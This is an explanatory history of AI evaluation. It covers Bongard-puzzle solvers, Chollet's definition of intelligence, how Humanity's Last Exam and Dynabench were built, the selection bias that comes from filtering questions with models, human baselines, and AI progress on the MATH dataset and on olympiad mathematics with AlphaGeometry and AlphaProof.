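Maksimov chose the operations by hand, and the program found ways to chain them together. It is not known to have solved any of Bongard's hundred puzzles. Foundalis reports that Maksimov used a separate set of 48 puzzles designed for the program, and that some of their rules, such as one about the perimeter of the convex hull, suited its operations much better than they suited people. Memory was so limited that Maksimov had to remove parts of the program that a particular puzzle didn't need. Removing them narrowed the search, but he could choose what to remove only because he already knew the answer.

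In 1993 Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano, at the Japanese company NTT, reported that their program RF4 had solved 41 of Bongard's hundred puzzles, each within a few seconds. But people had translated the pictures into logical formulas first, so RF4 did no vision. It searched for a formula that was true of every picture on the left and false of every picture on the right. For problem 38, it found that every picture on the left contains a polygon and an oval, and that the polygon is larger. This is much easier to find when the input already identifies the polygon and the oval and gives their sizes.

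Foundalis objects that the translators could hardly avoid giving away answers. In problem 85, the program has no lines to count if they describe the triangle as a polygon with three angles, but they have done the hard part themselves if they describe it as three lines. They could list every detail of the picture and leave the program to choose, but for irregular shapes the formula would be too long to search. Saito and Nakano gave no examples of their input for these puzzles, so Foundalis had to guess what the formulas looked like. The score reflects the translators' work as well as RF4's, but nobody can say how many of the 41 solutions depended on this kind of help.

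### Phaeaco, and the figure of about ten

Foundalis wanted to remove the human translator. His program, Phaeaco, starts from the pixels of twelve 100-by-100 pictures. It detects lines, curves, dots and the points where lines meet, and builds a description of each picture. Then it combines the six descriptions on each side and looks for a feature that differs between the sides.

In problem 2, for example, Phaeaco measures an average area of about 2,009 pixels for the figures on the left and 151 for those on the right. A statistical test shows that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the program proposes area as the rule. It then checks every picture and confirms the rule, since the smallest figure on the left covers 1,348 pixels and the largest on the right covers 244. When it finds no such difference, Phaeaco goes back to single pictures and tries other ideas, such as counting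 the lines, until it runs out of new ones.

Many of these steps are random, so the program can solve a puzzle on one run and fail on the next. In 100 runs on each puzzle, it succeeded 99 times on problem 3 (outline against solid), 82 times on problem 2, 20 times on problem 4 (convex against concave) and 13 times on problem 22 (figures of equal or unequal size). Foundalis describes at least 15 of Bongard's puzzles that the program solved at least some of the time. Depeweg and colleagues count only the puzzles it solved reliably, which they put at around ten. The figure of about ten in later accounts is therefore for Phaeaco, and the figure of 41 is for RF4.

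Foundalis still programmed much of Phaeaco by hand, including detectors for lines and curves, a routine for recognising circles and ellipses, and a way to compute a convex hull. He also gave extra weight to the difference between outlined and solid figures, which is one reason Phaeaco solved problem 3 faster than any other. It could learn some concepts, such as "triangle", from drawings and phrases that a person supplied.

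Encouragingly, Phaeaco could solve two puzzles that Foundalis hadn't added any code for. In problem 56, the figures within each picture on the left are either all outlined or all solid. Once Phaeaco could solve that puzzle, it could also solve problem 22, where the figures within a picture have equal areas, and problem 39, where the lines within a picture have the same slope. But Foundalis writes that this was the only such case he observed, because Bongard seldom used the same abstract idea in more than two or three puzzles.

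### How a grammar of pictures finds a rule

Depeweg and colleagues took the idea of combining parts much further in a paper they posted in 2018. A later version appeared in the journal *Cognitive Science* in 2024 as *Solving Bongard Problems with a Visual Language and Pragmatic Constraints*.

The program begins with image processing. Depeweg and colleagues made clean, high-resolution copies of the pictures so that smudges and rough edges would not interfere. Standard software then splits each picture into connected shapes, which the researchers call figures. It tests whether each figure is a circle, a triangle or a rectangle, and measures properties such as size, position and elongation.

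Next comes a grammar, a set of building rules that determines which sentences about the pictures are possible. A sentence names a side, left or right, and makes a statement about the pictures there. The statement might be that a certain set of figures isn't empty, that it has exactly two members, or that it has more members than another set. The set can be all the figures, or just the circles, triangles or rectangles, and the program can narrow it further with filters such as "solid", "large" or "inside". For problem 27, one possible sentence is:

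RIGHT: >(OUTLINE(FIGURES), SOLID(FIGURES))

This means that each picture on the right has more outlined figures than solid ones. Since filters can apply to sets that are already filtered, the grammar allows an unlimited number of sentences.

Many of them will fit any given puzzle, so the program needs a way to rank them. It uses Bayes' rule:

P(rule | pictures) ∝ P(pictures | rule) × P(rule)

The last term is the prior, the probability of a rule before the program takes the pictures into account. Building a rule means making a series of choices from menus. If a menu has k options and there is no information about which are more popular, each option has a probability of 1/k the first time the program uses that menu. Every further choice multiplies the total by another fraction, so long rules start with a low probability. (The formula also slightly favours rules that use the same option twice.)

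The middle term, the likelihood, is 1 if the rule is true of all six pictures on its own side and false of all six on the other. Otherwise it is 0. It is also 0 if the rule mentions something that the pictures never show. Depeweg and colleagues justify this last restriction by treating each puzzle as an attempt to communicate. If Bongard had a rule about circles in mind, he would have drawn some circles. They report that they couldn't get the program to work without this restriction, which removes a huge number of pointless rules.

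Nobody can list every rule, so the program explores them by a random walk. It repeatedly replaces part of the current rule with a new piece, and is more likely to keep the change if the new rule scores better. During the walk it can keep rules that make some mistakes, because a bad rule may lead to a good one, but at the end it discards every imperfect rule. It collects 300,000 samples for each puzzle and estimates a rule's probability from the share of samples in which the rule appears.

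Problem 6, which contrasts triangles with quadrilaterals, is an example. To build the rule "on the left, there is a triangle", the program chooses one of 2 sides, one of 8 kinds of statement and one of 17 ways to specify a set. The prior is 1/2 × 1/8 × 1/17, or 1/272. The rule "on the left, there is exactly one triangle" requires one more choice, a number from 1 to 4, so its prior is 1/1,088. Both rules fit all twelve pictures, so both have a likelihood of 1, and the shorter one should be four times as probable. The rule "on the left, there is an outlined figure" doesn't separate the two sides, so its likelihood is 0.

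The program's samples match this calculation. The shorter rule made up 69% of them and the longer one 17%, a ratio of almost exactly four to one. For the right side, the top rule was that the figures have more corners than those on the left. Bongard's answer was "quadrangles", but the grammar has no term for that. Depeweg and colleagues accepted the rule about corners as reasonable.

### What 35 solved puzzles are worth

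Depeweg and colleagues tested the program on 39 of Bongard's hundred puzzles and judged that it had solved 35. They left out puzzles that need knowledge of the world or advanced image processing, such as those in which one shape partly hides another, and puzzles whose answers the grammar couldn't express. They acknowledge that the program would have failed the other 61, so it solved 90% of the chosen puzzles but 35% of the full set. They marked the answers themselves, and counted a puzzle as solved only if all three of them found the rules reasonable.

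In the other four puzzles, the program found the intended rule but ranked a different one higher. For problem 27, it preferred "more outlined figures than circles" on the right, which is also true. In problem 66, the unconnected circles lie along a horizontal line on the left and a vertical line on the right, and the pictures also contain joined circles, which the image processing treats as a single figure. The program found a rule that fits, but Depeweg and colleagues say it did so for the wrong reasons. Linhares predicted this kind of trouble for a program that divides a picture into objects before it compares the pictures.

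The same weakness helps explain why the newer program's higher total doesn't mean it could do everything the older one could. Phaeaco usually solved problem 85 because it detects individual lines. That puzzle isn't among the 39, and the grammar has no term for the separate lines of a triangle.

The 35 are not simply the puzzles people find easiest, either. Foundalis gave Bongard's 100 puzzles to 31 students at Indiana University, none of them studying mathematics, physics or computer science. They had an hour and earned ten cents for each correct answer. In problem 28, there are more solid circles than outlined circles on the left and the reverse on the right, with other shapes mixed in. None of the 21 students who tried it found the rule. Depeweg and colleagues' program found it because "solid", "outline", "circles" and "more than" are all in its grammar and it can try thousands of combinations.

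Problem 37 shows a similar contrast. The rule is whether a triangle is above or below a circle, and each picture also contains a square that doesn't matter. Only 3 of 25 students solved it, although 23 of 30 had solved problem 36, which has the same rule without the squares. Depeweg and colleagues count both among the program's successes. (Bongard put the two puzzles next to each other, and Foundalis found that people usually solve the second easily when they have just done the first. He deliberately kept them apart in his experiment.)

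On problem 100, people have the advantage instead. The puzzle shows one letter in various styles on the left and another on the right. All 14 students who got that far solved it, in five seconds on average, faster than any other puzzle. Depeweg and colleagues excluded it because their program had no knowledge of letters. The students had learned letters years before, so even Bongard's simple drawings test prior knowledge as well as perception and reasoning.

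A count of solved puzzles therefore depends heavily on what the designer has supplied. Foundalis illustrates this with an imaginary program that stores Bongard's hundred answers in a list. A person looks at a puzzle and types in its number, and the program prints the answer. The program would score 100 out of 100, although the person recognises every puzzle for it.

None of the real solvers was nearly that bad. Depeweg and colleagues avoided adding terms that would help with only one puzzle, and their program still had to find each rule among a vast number of alternatives. But they chose the vocabulary after studying the puzzles, picking shapes, properties and relations that appear in many of them. That makes sense for modelling how people might solve Bongard problems, but it is a poor way to find out whether the program could cope with a new one. A better test would be to fix the vocabulary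 first and then have somebody else draw the puzzles.

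## 2019 to 2025: rules for building replacement tests

In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that AI test scores can reflect the developers' work as well as the system's, as they did with the Bongard solvers. Over the next six years, other researchers worked out practical rules for replacing tests that had become too easy for models. Many also kept only the questions that the models of the time got wrong, a shortcut that is still controversial.

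### Chollet's case against measuring skill alone

A high score shows that a system has a skill, but not how the system acquired it. Chollet points out that developers can give a system almost any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying huge amounts of training data. A chess program can win because its programmers wrote in rules for judging positions, or because it has trained on millions of games. Either way, it may be useless at draughts, which a human chess player could learn in an afternoon.

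Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. The definition depends on priors, experience and generalization difficulty. Priors are the relevant knowledge and abilities a system has before it starts practising a task. Phaeaco's include its detectors for lines and curves, and a person's include the ability to see a picture as a set of separate objects. Experience is the relevant new information the system gets from practice, so seeing the same example a second time adds nothing. Generalization difficulty measures how little information practice provides about the test. It is zero if the simplest method that works on the practice examples also works on the test.

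He measures all three against the shortest program that would solve the task. Priors of 0.6, for example, mean that the system starts with 60% of the information in that program. For each task, his formula multiplies the value of the skill reached by the generalization difficulty, then divides by the sum of priors and experience. The system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks in the chosen range. (The full version also averages over different courses of training.)

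Suppose two programs reach the same skill, with a value of 1, on a task whose generalization difficulty is 0.5. The first starts with 60% of the solution and gets another 20% from practice, so its score is 0.5 / (0.6 + 0.2), or about 0.6. The second starts with 10% and gets 15% from practice, so its score is 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.15), or 2. An ordinary benchmark would give them equal scores, but by Chollet's measure the second is about three times as intelligent on this task.

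Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that solves a task. The formula is useful mainly as a guide to test design. Even without knowing how much experience a model has had, a designer can set tasks that neither the model nor its developers have seen, so that nobody could have prepared the model for them. Chollet also wanted tests to state which priors they assume and, when comparing AI with people, to assume only priors that people share. He built the first ARC-AGI on these principles.

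Skill tests are still useful when the task is known. A hospital that wants a model to read X-rays cares how accurately it reads them, not how many X-rays it needed for training. Learning efficiency matters more when future tasks are unknown, as they are for anyone judging how close AI is to doing whatever people can do. The choice of priors is also open to dispute, because a machine has no particular reason to start where people start. Chollet accepts that a test built on human priors measures a human-like form of intelligence.

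### Making a test hard to game and easy to mark

New tasks prevent a model from scoring well by remembering answers. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE), asked experts for original questions that a quick web search would not answer. The benchmark has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. They gave the questions to models with and without a search tool. If a model succeeded only with the tool, a person reviewed the question and removed it if the answer was easy to find online. Requiring original questions is a weaker rule than Chollet's, because developers who know the test covers chemistry can still train a model on a great deal of chemistry.

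Models may learn from questions once they are published, so Phan and colleagues also kept a private test set. If a model does much better on the public questions than on private ones of similar difficulty, it has probably learned from the public ones. Some models can now also look up answers during the test. Zoom warns in its *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* that search engines have indexed copies of HLE, which may inflate the scores of AI agents that search the web without a filter.

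Of the nine tests in the current index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, five are private, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Secrecy has a price, though, because outsiders can't find mistakes in questions they can't read. HLE's organisers ran a bounty programme for errors in the published questions, which would have been impossible with a fully private test. (It is also still unknown whether privacy slows saturation.)

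Free-form answers make it hard to score by guessing. About 24% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) are multiple-choice, with at least five options each. A model that guessed at random on these and got everything else wrong would average at most about 4.8%. GPT-4o scored 2.7% when HLE was released. It could score below the guessing rate because HLE's builders had already dropped many of the questions it happened to get right. Phan and colleagues caution that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

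Objective marking keeps the score from depending on the marker's taste. Humanity's Last Exam bans open-ended questions, so an AI judge only has to decide whether a model's final answer matches the key. But this rule also excludes essays, experimental designs and research plans. The International Mathematical Olympiad can set open-ended proofs because trained people mark them and there are only six problems.

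Errors in the answer key do little harm if they affect far fewer questions than the best model misses. If 10% of the answers in the key are wrong and the best model scores 30%, the errors can account for at most a seventh of the missing points. If the best model scores 85%, they could account for up to two-thirds.

A test also needs room for scores above human level, or it can't show which of two superhuman models is better. HLE has this room because it covers so many subjects that no one person could answer every question, and the mathematics test FrontierMath has it because its problems are research-level. Leaving this room is harder in tests of everyday abilities, because a person can already count the cups in a photograph correctly, for example, and a model can't do better than that.

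### What a fair human baseline requires

In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from studies that evaluated AI models. They concluded that the methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to compare people and models reliably, although developers often use such comparisons to claim superhuman performance. They used measurement theory to write a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines.

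Kang and colleagues' audit of vision-language benchmarks found similar gaps. Only one paper stated a time limit for human test-takers, and only one gave their screen resolution.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving people and AI systems the same instructions, examples, response format and tools. It also proposes that the people be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education or its equivalent. That sample is sensible for everyday tasks but wouldn't work for HLE, where it would probably score close to zero on questions about Tiberian Hebrew pronunciation or the tendons of hummingbirds. For HLE, it is more useful to compare a model with specialists, each in their own field, and a report should make clear that the model is being compared with many people at once.

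Testing people and machines under identical conditions is not always fair. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) draws on the researcher Chaz Firestone's 2020 distinction between performance and competence. A system may have an ability but fail a test of it because of how the test is given. For example, requiring a single number with no written working might not hinder a person, who can work silently, but could hinder a model that reasons by writing out its steps. Letting the model write out its steps would make the conditions less equal but the comparison more informative.

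A practical compromise is to let the conditions differ where there is a reason and to report the difference. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to do this in their reports on dangerous chemical and biological abilities. If a human baseline is not feasible, they should explain why and give another reference point, such as the scores of earlier models or expert judgement.

### Dynabench: people against the model

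None of these rules guarantees that a new test will be hard, so some benchmark builders have used AI models to choose the questions. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a website where people try to write examples that a model gets wrong but another person gets right. In one task, the model judged whether a review was positive, negative or neutral, and workers edited a sentence from a real review until the model misjudged it. Other people then checked that the workers' own label was correct. After each round, the team could train a new model on the collected examples and use it in the next round.

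The site opened with four tasks: judging reviews, answering questions about a passage, detecting hate speech, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At launch, between 33% and 44% of the examples collected for each task were confirmed model errors. These rates can't be compared across tasks, because the models and instructions differed, but they show that people could still fool systems that did well on ordinary tests. On the sentence task, models that scored above 90% on two standard datasets scored no higher than 50% on the later rounds of examples, where random guessing would give about 33%.

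The hate-speech task offers some evidence that the method also leads to better models. Over four rounds, the error rate fell as each new model trained on the examples that had fooled its predecessors. The gains carried over to HateCheck, a set of diagnostic tests that Dynabench's workers had not written. The last model scored 94% on it and beat the models tested in the HateCheck paper.

Kiela and colleagues discuss several objections to their own method. Sentences that people write to trick a model may be unlike ordinary language. In one earlier experiment, a question-answering model trained only on such examples got worse at normal questions, although training on a mixture of both kinds avoided this. Workers may also concentrate on one model's weakness, and the next model may fix that weakness but lose an ability that earlier models had. Kiela and colleagues suggest testing every model on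 all past rounds as well as on good fixed tests.

Writing questions that fool models but that people can answer also gets harder as models improve. In the same line of work on question answering, valid examples took longer to write against stronger models, and the resulting questions were harder for people too. The examples for the sentence task cost about a dollar each, compared with 50 to 64 cents for two ordinary datasets, and Kiela and colleagues expected the cost to rise in later rounds. They were betting that such benchmarks would last long enough to justify the cost.

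### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

HLE used AI models to screen questions from experts. Nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees, competed for a prize pool of $500,000. They tested each question on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, before submitting it. A question with a free-form answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, because that model might have guessed.

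Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts and produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then graded these questions and helped contributors improve them, and a second round of review selected the final set. *Nature* published a version of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, in January 2026.

When *Humanity's Last Exam* was released a year earlier, o1 had scored 8.0%. OpenAI's o3-mini, which could take only the questions without images, scored 13.4%. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. Claude Mythos Preview tops Zoom's list with the 64.7% that Anthropic reported in April 2026, just ahead of the 64.5% it reported for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Artificial Analysis measured 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 54.9% for Claude Opus 5 in its own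 tests, according to its *Humanity's Last Exam* page. Some of the nine-point difference for Fable 5 may come from tools, since Zoom's list is for agents that have them.

Errors in HLE's answer key matter more at these scores than they did in 2025. Reviewers were not expected to verify solutions that would take more than five minutes to check. In a later audit of 200 questions, experts disagreed with an estimated 15.4% of the official answers, plus or minus about five points. If all those official answers are wrong, they could account for about 44% of the points missed by a model that scores 64.7%. When models scored under 10%, the same errors could account for only about a sixth of the missed points.

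Disagreement doesn't always mean that the key is wrong. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that settled the question, and the others did not. The disagreement rate also depends heavily on the review procedure. For questions on biology, chemistry and health, it was about 18% after several reviewers had weighed in and the authors had replied, but 25% if one expert's dissent was enough. Even so, selecting questions that models fail can greatly increase the error rate. Suppose 5% of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong keys, and the models correctly answer 80% of the rest. The filter keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty questions but only 190 of the 950 sound ones, so about 21% of the resulting test is faulty.

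Artificial Analysis now lists HLE among its legacy tests. Its current index instead uses HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions with free-form answers. Half test reasoning and half test knowledge.

### Why selection can make a model look worse than it is

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly each time it is run. On one run it gets about 500 right, and a benchmark builder keeps only the questions it got wrong. The model's score on the new benchmark is therefore 0% for that run. But the kept questions are no harder for it than the discarded ones, so on a rerun it scores about 50%, even though the model has not changed.

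The jump is small if the model's answers are consistent. Suppose it has a 95% chance of success on half the questions and a 5% chance on the other half. It still gets about 500 right, but now about 475 of its 500 failures are from the half it usually gets wrong. On a rerun it gets about 48 of the 500 right, or 9.5%. If it always gave the same answers, its score would stay at zero. Phan and colleagues tested the four models named above, which had been used to screen HLE's questions, on the finished benchmark. The models scored between 2.7% and 8.0%, which Phan and colleagues attribute to this kind of inconsistency. The effect was therefore modest for HLE, though large enough to matter when all the scores were so low.

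Consistent answers cause a different problem when the builder compares models. Suppose models A and B each answer 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, and which questions B gets right is unrelated to which ones A gets right. If the builder keeps only the questions A got wrong, A scores 0% and B still scores about 50%, and rerunning the models won't correct this. B now looks far better than A only because the builder used A's failures to choose the questions.

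One remedy is to let a panel of models vote and drop only the questions that many of them answer correctly. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, shows why a model's own vote still can't help it. Its vote matters only when the other models' votes are exactly at the threshold, and the question is then kept if the model fails it and dropped if the model passes.

Such cases become rarer as the panel grows. If every model has an independent 50% chance on each question, and the builder keeps questions that fewer than half of the panel pass, a given model's answer determines whether a question is kept about 38% of the time on a panel of four. The share falls to 18% on a panel of 20 and 8% on a panel of 100. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, so the true figures would differ. A bigger panel doesn't help in the same way under HLE's rule for free-form questions,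 because a correct answer from any model removes the question.

Selection therefore distorts a comparison between two models least when neither model, nor a close relative of either, was used to choose the questions. At HLE's release, o1 scored 7.8% on the questions without images and DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5%. Only o1 had been used to screen the questions, so its lower score is no evidence that it was the weaker model. The models that scored over 50% in 2026 can be compared more fairly, because none of them existed when contributors wrote the original questions.

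*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) filtered existing datasets with several models in turn. Stronger filters lowered every model's score, but the ranking depended on which model did the filtering. A model could drop in the ranking when it was built on the same pretrained model as the filter.

The damage seems to be smaller with larger panels. Li looked at MMLU-Pro, whose builders had removed the original MMLU questions that too many models on a panel could answer. Llama-2 models and their relatives had half the votes. The order of models changed more on the remaining questions than on comparison sets of similar difficulty, but mainly among descendants of Llama-2 and models weak enough to be close to guessing. Li could not establish that any pair had swapped places among the voting models and the models unrelated to them. On the programming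 benchmark BigCodeBench, a model was still penalized for its own vote when Li scored its answers to a differently worded prompt, so collecting new answers doesn't necessarily remove the penalty.

A builder who filters questions with a particular model may also be unable to repeat the procedure once that model is unavailable. For TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, researchers discarded questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, then wrote more without that filter. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) found that other GPT-3 models did much better on the unfiltered part. To check whether developers had trained models on the old questions, the paper introduced a set of new ones. This set was meant to match the whole test, but it covers only the unfiltered part because the GPT-3 model used for filtering was no longer available.

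### Do exams for people work on machines?

Even a carefully built exam may measure something different in an AI model than in a person. A student who passes a hard chemistry exam can usually also read a label, count test tubes and notice that a bottle is in the wrong place, so the exam doesn't test these skills. A model might pass the same exam without them, and an employer who treats its mark like a student's could be badly misled.

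The usual reply is that an exam score is still good evidence about the tasks in the exam. Phan and colleagues defend HLE this way, writing that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on questions with definite answers but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own. That may be enough for a user who mostly needs answers to difficult factual questions. Researchers can test whether the score predicts anything else by giving the same models both the exam and the other tasks. The objection is therefore a much stronger reason to limit the conclusions drawn from exams than to stop using them.

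*Humanity's First Exam*, by Google researchers (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), tests abilities that examiners take for granted. It has 544 prompts that are easy for people and that a leading model would be surprising to see fail. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, so the test was nearly saturated from the start by the usual measure. The prompts come in groups of four similar ones, and the models' average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a group.

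Much of that fall is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time on independent tries will be right four times in a row only about 89% of the time. The lower figure is still useful to anyone who wants to rely on a model without checking every answer. Across the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception. This weakness could easily go unnoticed on an exam like HLE, where only about 14% of the questions include an image.

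## 2019 to 2025: olympiad mathematics from open challenge to gold medal

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) met most of the criteria for replacement tests long before AI researchers worked them out. It has new problems every summer, expert markers, and points for proofs instead of guessable answers. It also provides an unusually good human baseline, because hundreds of contestants are scored on every problem. In 2019 a group of researchers made an IMO gold medal a public challenge for AI. In 2025 systems from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 of the 42 points, enough for gold.

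### A challenge with strict rules

Many olympiad problems need an opening idea that the question doesn't suggest. In Quanta Magazine's *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold* (2020), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who won a gold medal in 1987 and had joined the challenge, compared this with Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. The product of all the known primes, plus 1, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of them, so its prime factors must be new. Anyone can check this argument, but Buzzard said that computers could not be made to come up with it. Leonardo de Moura, who created the software the team planned to use, expected the software to score about zero if it entered that year.

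The software was Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. Under the proposed rules of the IMO Grand Challenge, the AI would receive each problem in Lean and answer with a Lean proof that the computer could check within ten minutes. It would have the same time limit as the students, and as much computing power as its developers could supply. It could not use the internet, and its developers would have to release it as open-source software before the first day of the contest. Nobody would have to judge whether an argument was clear enough, but the AI, unlike the students, would get no partial credit.

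### The MATH dataset and the forecasts it embarrassed

Other researchers chose a test that was much easier to mark, because only the final answers counted. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presented 12,500 problems from American school contests, 5,000 of them for testing. In one of the easier problems, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the question is how many different pairs he can choose. He can take two yellow marbles (1 way) or two of different colours (6 ways), so the answer is 7.

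The best model scored 6.9%. Six university students tried 20 of the problems in an hour without a calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time IMO gold medallist got 18. The human sample was very small, but people were clearly ahead of the models.

Larger models scored only slightly higher. A version of GPT-2 with about fifteen times as many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) as the smallest version scored 6.9%, compared with 5.4% for the smaller one. Hendrycks and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, more than 10²³ times as many as GPT-3 had. They concluded that strong performance would probably need new algorithms. They also found that models did worse when they wrote out their working before answering, though researchers later found the opposite with stronger models.

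Jacob Steinhardt, one of the dataset's creators, set up a forecasting contest with cash prizes in August 2021. The forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by June 30, 2022. On that exact day, researchers released a result of 50.3% (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). Their model, Minerva, had extra training on a large amount of mathematical text. If the result had come out a day later, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. But 50.3% was already near the 75th percentile of a forecast for 2026, made by a separate group that Steinhardt had hired for its good record.

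The next year's forecasts were more accurate. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the best score reached 69.6% by June 2023, a little below the middle of his predicted range. Barnett's Metaculus forecasting question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), resolved at 94.8% in January 2025. In less than four years, MATH had gone from a test that seemed out of reach to one near its ceiling.

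### Odds on a gold medal

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write about AI risk, disagreed about how soon an AI would win gold at the IMO. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that it would happen by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. At the time, OpenAI described its Lean prover as "still very far from best-student performance".

Yudkowsky and Christiano staked reputation, measured in bits, instead of money. Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal a probability of 16%, and Christiano 8%, so Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit if an AI won gold. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. In 2025, Christiano accepted that an AI had won gold. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast, but both men had thought a gold medal unlikely, and one event is weak evidence about whose general view of AI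 is right.

Professional forecasters did no better. In a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, experts put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal by the date it happened at 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, put it at 2.3%.

Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest replied that solving it was a very different achievement from winning gold. The commenter wrote that five of the six problems in 2015 suited specialised programs, which might have earned 35 points without being able to solve Problem 6, a hard question in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. In 2025 the AI systems earned 35 points and missed Problem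 6, again a hard combinatorics question, though they were not specialised programs of the kind the commenter had in mind.

### AlphaGeometry: guessing the missing point

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's AlphaGeometry, which combines a language model with a deduction engine, a program that applies fixed rules of geometry. The engine first derives every fact it can from the figure. If this does not solve the problem, the language model suggests an extra point or line, and the engine tries again.

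Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle with equal sides AB and AC has equal angles at B and C. The engine finds no proof from the three corners alone. The language model then adds D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD have the same three side lengths, so the engine can deduce that they have the same angles. An olympiad problem may need several such points, and there are infinitely many places to put them.

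To teach the language model where to put extra points, the team generated nearly a billion random geometric set-ups and ran the engine on them. For each fact the engine derived, they traced the proof backwards to find the points it used. If a proof used a point that was not needed to state the fact, that point became an example of a useful addition. The method used no human proofs and produced 100 million proofs, about 9 million of them with extra points.

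The team tested AlphaGeometry on 30 IMO geometry problems set since 2000, translated into the system's own language. The deduction engine solved 14 on its own, 18 with rules written by people, and 25 with the language model. Wu's method, an older algebraic technique that turns a figure into equations, solved 10 in the team's tests.

Later results make the language model's contribution look less important. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, got within four problems of AlphaGeometry with no language model at all. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that adding points at random solved 25 problems. The random program may have had a faster engine or more attempts, so this doesn't prove that AlphaGeometry's suggestions were useless. But a program can clearly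 score 25 without anything like the flash of insight that was supposed to make these problems a good test.

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) reports that AlphaGeometry2 solved 84% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54% for its predecessor, AlphaGeometry. It improved partly because its language could express more of the problems, 88% compared with 66%. Among the problems each version could express, the success rate therefore rose from about 82% to 95%.

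### AlphaProof: practising against a proof checker

Google's AlphaProof handles other kinds of problem, and treats a proof in Lean like a game. A position consists of the facts established so far and the goals still to prove. A move is a Lean command, called a tactic, that might split a goal into two cases or apply a known theorem. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a neural network suggests moves and estimates how many more the proof needs. A search program then follows the most promising moves, while Lean rejects any that are invalid. When no goals remain, the proof is complete and Lean has checked it.

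The network first trained on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 moves from proofs that people had written in Lean. To provide more practice, a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Some translations changed a problem's meaning, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the new statement. The network then learned from its own attempts by reinforcement learning, which makes successful behaviour more likely. Each move carried a one-point penalty, which encouraged short proofs.

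For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trained again during the test. It generated many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and practised on those until it could solve the original. On past IMO problems other than geometry, AlphaProof solved 33.2% with two minutes per problem on one Google AI chip, and 58.3% with an average of 500 chip-days per problem. Even with the extra computing, it solved only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems, compared with more than 70% in algebra and in number theory.

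In July 2024 Google tested AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 on that year's IMO. Experts translated the problems into formal language by hand. Four problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, generated hundreds of possible answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of them. AlphaProof then solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, each after two to three days of training on variants. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

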